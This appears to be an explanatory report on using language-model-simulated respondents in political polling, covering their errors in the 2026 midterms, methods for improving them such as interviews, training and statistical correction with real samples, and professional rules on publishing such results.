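The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count more. It combines the error shared by all races with the error that varies between them. Without the shared error, the figures would be about 6 points for the simulation (the square root of 8.3² − 5.7²) and 5 for the polls. The simulation was slightly worse on both parts. One election isn't enough to tell how large the difference usually is, especially when both methods missed the same national swing.

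Human polls can also pick up late changes. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared the final surveys of five national pollsters in six toss-up Senate races and found average errors of 2.1 to 7.15 points. These figures aren't directly comparable with Verasight's because they are plain averages, cover fewer races and come from polls taken much closer to the vote.

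The differences between groups of simulated voters were usually in the right direction but too small. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's simulated samples instead exaggerated group differences. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that GPT-6-sol gave probabilities, which keep some of a group's minority votes, while a single answer per persona drops them. The errors were largest for young voters, independents who leaned to neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. These are the voters whose choices are hardest to predict from a party label or a past vote.

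Matching the personas to the 2024 results may have caused part of the shift toward the Republicans. If Trump's 2024 voters stay home, a sample matched to the 2024 electorate contains too many of them. Many human pollsters make a similar adjustment, and Rothschild (2026) asks in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* whether it contributed to their miss.

A simulation of the national House vote in the midterms erred toward the Democrats instead. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave their personas biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. The model then decided in stages whether each persona would vote and for whom. The simulation produced a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The researchers listed a leftward bias among the method's persistent problems.

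That judgment looks different now that provisional results are available. *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate* (King, 2026) gives the Democrats 56.1% and the Republicans 42.4%, a lead of 13.7 points. *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (Montanaro and Conley, 2026) puts the lead at 14 points. The simulation therefore overestimated the Democratic lead by about 5 points, and the polling average underestimated it by about as much. The simulation had seemed far off when compared with the polls, but it was about as accurate as they were. However, this is a single national figure, in which errors among different groups of voters can cancel out.

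The two simulations erred in opposite directions in the same election, so a researcher can't repair such forecasts by subtracting a standard left-wing lean.

### Better prompts and answers people have already given

One of the cheapest remedies, which needs no new interviews, is to ask the model for the whole distribution of answers instead of having it play one person at a time, although this doesn't produce individual respondents. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that this method worked better than earlier role-playing methods on US political questions. Its accuracy also varied predictably between questions and groups, so a pollster could use the model where it tends to be accurate and interview people elsewhere.

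Adding simulated people helps even less. When Verasight's researchers increased the number from 500 to 5,000 in their earlier experiments, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Using newer models, combining models and adding live news didn't help either, and some of these changes made the answers worse.

A prompt can also include text written by real people. *PoSSUM* (2025) describes a system in which a model inferred social media users' survey answers from their posts during the 2024 US presidential campaign. This addresses an important objection to simulated polls, that they collect no new information from anyone. But people who post about politics aren't typical voters, and quotas for age or sex correct only part of that difference.

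Answers to earlier survey questions are more direct evidence. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, used a survey of 1,206 people taken after Taiwan's 2024 elections. They gave three open models each person's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, and had them predict that person's answers to 14 others. The prompt also contained the population's answer shares, so the models had some survey results to draw on.

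The best language model was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always guessing the most common answer and 47.0% for a regression on demographics alone. Demographics barely improved on guessing, so most of the useful information was in people's other answers. A random forest, an ordinary statistical method, reached 58.3% after training on about 960 of the respondents.

The models did worst on Taiwan's central political question, where people place themselves between independence (0) and unification (10). They averaged 23% correct, against 56% for the random forest. Two of the three models also gave answers that varied more than the real ones, with standard deviations 12% and 24% higher. That could happen if they predicted too few moderates, but the published figures don't show this directly.

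### Long interviews

An interview covers reasons and experiences that a questionnaire leaves out. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed people and gave the transcripts to a model, which answered survey questions as each of them. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, summarise the latest version of the study, which covers 1,052 US adults. Given only demographic details, the model matched 60.4% of a person's answers to questions it hadn't seen. Given both interview and survey information, it matched 72.8%. People matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers when asked again, so the interview and survey information closed about two thirds of the gap.

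This is the best result of any remedy for individual answers, but the gains were weaker for choices that involved real money. A high match rate can also hide a failure to tell people apart, because when most people give the same answer, a model can score well by giving it to nearly everyone. In the item-by-item results for GPT-4o, the simulations matched 78% of answers on whether men are better suited to politics than women, but the correlation between simulated and real answers was only 0.28.

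The main obstacle is the cost of the interviews, which took about two hours each. A pollster who can already reach 1,000 willing people could just ask them the new question. Interviews make more sense for a panel that will be asked hundreds of questions over several years. Even then, the simulation includes only people like those who agreed to a long interview, and someone has to check that the transcript doesn't already contain the answer.

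### Training on surveys and transfer to new questions

Researchers can also train a model on published survey results, so that it learns how groups tend to answer. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model small enough to run on a laptop, which needed no interviews or individual records. The researchers measured its error as the share of its answers that would have to change to match the real distribution.

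The trained model's error was 4.5% on unseen questions from the kinds of survey it had trained on, slightly lower than the 5.1% for a statistical model that used only demographics and the 5.6% from giving every group the national figures. On a set of entirely new questions from unfamiliar surveys, its error was 4.7%, compared with 3.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5 with just a few examples in their prompts.

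Models trained on one set of surveys can fail badly on a very different one. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,229 Pew questions, with separate answer distributions for 22 groups. When tested on a diet survey, these models missed Americans' average daily energy intake by 181%. Training on earlier answers from the diet survey reduced the error to 7%, only slightly better than the 8% from simply reusing people's answers from the previous wave. On two new opinion questions, models trained on the same panel's earlier answers to other questions still had errors of 34% and 63%. All four models were small and are now old, so the exact figures are out of date.

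### Correcting an average with a small real sample

With statistical correction, researchers adjust the average of the simulated answers and leave the errors in individual answers uncorrected. They survey a random sample of real people, measure how far the simulated answers for those people differ from their real ones, and use the difference to adjust the average. One version of this method is prediction-powered inference.

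Suppose a researcher asks 400 randomly chosen voters whether they support a wealth tax. She also has a model predict each person's answer from age, education and similar facts.

| | Model predicts yes | Model predicts no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer yes | 200 | 32 | 232 (58%) |
| Real answer no | 80 | 88 | 168 (42%) |
| Total | 280 (70%) | 120 (30%) | 400 |

The model then predicts answers for 100,000 people in a census file who never took the survey, and it predicts yes for 72% of them. Among the surveyed people, the model's figure was 12 points too high, so the researcher subtracts 12 from 72 and gets 60%. This is 2 points above the survey's 58% because the sample, compared with the census file, included slightly too few of the kinds of people the model predicts will say yes.

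She can also give the model less weight:

corrected average = real average + λ × (simulated average in the census file − simulated average in the sample)

With λ = 1, the result is 60%. With λ = 0, she ignores the model and keeps the survey's 58%. In this example, giving the model full weight makes the estimate less precise than the survey alone, with a margin of error of 5.1 points instead of 4.8, because the model is wrong about 112 of the 400 people and its errors vary more than the answers. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 59% and the margin falls to 4.4 points, about what a survey of 480 people would give.

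Krsteski and colleagues compared several ways to produce the simulated answers, with and without a correction based on 100 real answers. The figures are averages over the diet question and the two opinion questions. The last column shows how much larger a purely human sample would need to be to match that precision.

| Source of the simulated answers | Error without correction | Error with correction | Gain in sample size |
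|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic prompt | 56% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Prompt with a summary of past answers | 51% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Training on the same survey's earlier answers | 35% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Training on other surveys | 86% | 3.5% | 1.3% |

The drop in error is large, but it is little evidence of the models' value, because the 100 real answers would give an unbiased average without any simulation. The last column shows what the models add. The largest gain on any one question was 14%, equivalent to 14 more interviews. These results use a λ chosen from the data. With full weight on the simulated answers, every method did worse than the human answers alone, losing between 32% and 43% of the sample's value on average. Krsteski and colleagues also found that a team with few human answers should use most of them for the correction instead of for training.

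Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested the method on 83 questions from two large US surveys, with census data on more than three million people. Language models increased the effective sample size by less than 3%. For the General Social Survey, which had 3,544 respondents, that is equivalent to about 100 extra interviews. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier survey answers increased it by about 7% to 12%.

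Language models are more useful for a new question that has no earlier answers to train on. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions were about as good as those of a conventional model trained on nearly 1,000 answers. The gain depends on how well predictions follow the differences between people:

effective sample size = n / (1 − R²)

Here n is the number of real respondents, and R² is the share of the variation in their answers that the predictions explain. With an R² of 0.10, 1,000 interviews combined with the predictions give about as precise an estimate as 1,110 interviews alone. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer explains almost none of the variation, even if that answer is the most common one.

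A pollster with many questions also has to decide how to divide the human interviews among them. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) points out that a model's accuracy on a question doesn't necessarily show how valuable another human answer would be. Before the survey starts, the pollster can't see how the model's predictions relate to real answers.

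### What the correction cannot restore

Correcting a simulation's averages with real survey data doesn't change the individual simulated voters. Suppose some real voters want both a wealth tax and stricter asylum limits, but no simulated voter does. A researcher can correct the share who support each policy until both figures are right, but the simulation will still contain nobody who supports both. Giving some personas more weight doesn't help, because none of them hold that combination of views.

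She can apply the formula directly to the share of voters who hold both views. The simulated share is zero in both the census file and the sample, so the two cancel and the formula returns the survey's own figure. If 80 of the 400 real people hold both views, the estimate is 20%. Because the simulation has no such voters, she has only those 80 answers to learn how they would vote, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

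The correction also carries over the survey's faults. Wei and Zhu warn that it doesn't fix the bias that arises when a survey misses some people or when people refuse to take part. According to Rothschild, the final polling average before the 2026 midterms had the Democrats ahead by 8.9 points, about 5 points less than their eventual lead. A simulation corrected with those polls would have had about the same error.

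### Acceptable and unacceptable uses

Simulated voters are easiest to defend when someone will check the result before relying on it. A survey designer can run a draft questionnaire through a model to find ambiguous questions or missing answer options. If the model flags a phrase as having two meanings, she can check whether it does. But she shouldn't use the model to estimate how rewording a question will change people's answers. Hou and Wang cite a study of nine models in which wording changes didn't reliably have the effects they have on people.

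Researchers can also use simulated voters to explore hypotheses, for example by trying out twenty messages on them and testing the most promising few on real voters. However, simulated effects are often too large. In Hou and Wang's reanalysis of two collections of experiments, GPT-4's estimated effect was larger than the human one in 68% of cases in one collection and 53% in the other. A researcher who plans a study expecting an effect of 6 points when the real one is 3 will recruit only a quarter of the people she needs.

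*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, by Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, proposes quality checks at this early stage for teams that lack the resources for a full comparison with survey data. Passing such a check may justify using a model to plan research, but not publishing its answers as public opinion.

The dispute over publication is partly about the purpose of polls. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* argues that polls exist to gather new data, while a simulation only processes what its makers put in. It also quotes a defender of simulation, Ben Warner of the company Electric Twin, who describes the task as using data on perhaps 5,000 people to predict their answers to another question. By that description, Electric Twin sells predictions, which clients can judge by their accuracy as long as nobody presents them as interviews.

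Other defenders point to the weaknesses of human polls. Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* notes that 36% of the people Pew called in 1997 agreed to talk, compared with 6% in 2018. *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (2023) calls simulated answers "arguably as much human as machine", since models learn from what people write. It compares simulated polls with focus groups of a few dozen people in a shopping mall, and doesn't propose replacing votes with simulations. The comparison is reasonable for a badly recruited focus group, but not for a random sample, whose likely error a pollster can calculate. Falling response rates also weaken the surveys that simulations need for their personas, training and correction.

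Readers often can't tell whether a figure comes from simulated voters or a real survey. Axios reported results from the simulation company Aaru as the views of American adults and later had to add an editor's note, according to Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* The poll aggregator 50+1 (2026) excludes such releases from its collection of polls.

In its June 2026 code of ethics, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the US pollsters' professional body, doesn't count AI-generated answers as research participants and requires anyone who includes them in an opinion study to identify them (AAPOR, 2026). It also reserves words such as "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people. According to AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026), researchers must also explain how they generated artificial samples and report how many human responses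 an estimate rests on. The number of human responses is the most useful detail for a reader, because it shows when a "sample" of 10,000 includes only 100 people.

Courtney Kennedy, Pew's vice president for methods, says in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) that Pew doesn't simulate public opinion at all.

Simulated survey results are least suitable for publication when they describe small groups. Ricottone (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, summarises a report in which an AAPOR task force rates replacing respondents as the riskiest use of AI, partly because simulated answers from marginalised groups are too uniform. Chen and colleagues tested how this affects decisions by using simulated respondents to choose which group a team should target. The simulated answers pointed to the wrong group in 50% to 72%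 of cases and made the gaps between groups two to four times too large. A real subsample could correct such figures, but with 30 people in a group the correction is too imprecise to be of much use.

### Simulated focus groups for political parties

Parties use focus groups, in which six to ten people discuss a topic, to learn how voters reason as well as what they think. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a party can use simulated focus groups. The answer depends first on the purpose. If the party wants to see how people form opinions and identities in conversation, it needs real people, however good the simulation is. Simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and suppress minority views.

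If the party only wants to compare messages or options, whether it can rely on simulated voters depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how closely the simulation is based on data about real voters. Personas that a chatbot invents are acceptable for internal brainstorming. Higher stakes require better data, and for the most serious decisions the party can use a simulation to choose what to test, but must test it on people before acting. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Novelli says that no party should decide whether to join an alliance based on simulated voters. He also warns that models tend to miss outliers, who can change what others think.

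These rules are a judgment based on earlier research, and nobody has yet shown that parties make better decisions by following them. The weakest part is the reliance on better data, because Pew and Verasight both built personas from real data and still got large errors. The ranking by purpose is more convincing. When a party compares ten slogans, a wrong ranking means one more round of testing, but when it wants to know why its voters are leaving, it may have nothing to check the answer against.

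Novelli and colleagues also describe "results shopping", in which a faction commissions simulations until one supports its position. Human focus groups carry the same risk, but each one costs money and takes weeks to organise, while a simulation can be run fifty times in an afternoon. A party that uses simulations should record every run, including the prompts, and let rival factions see all the records.
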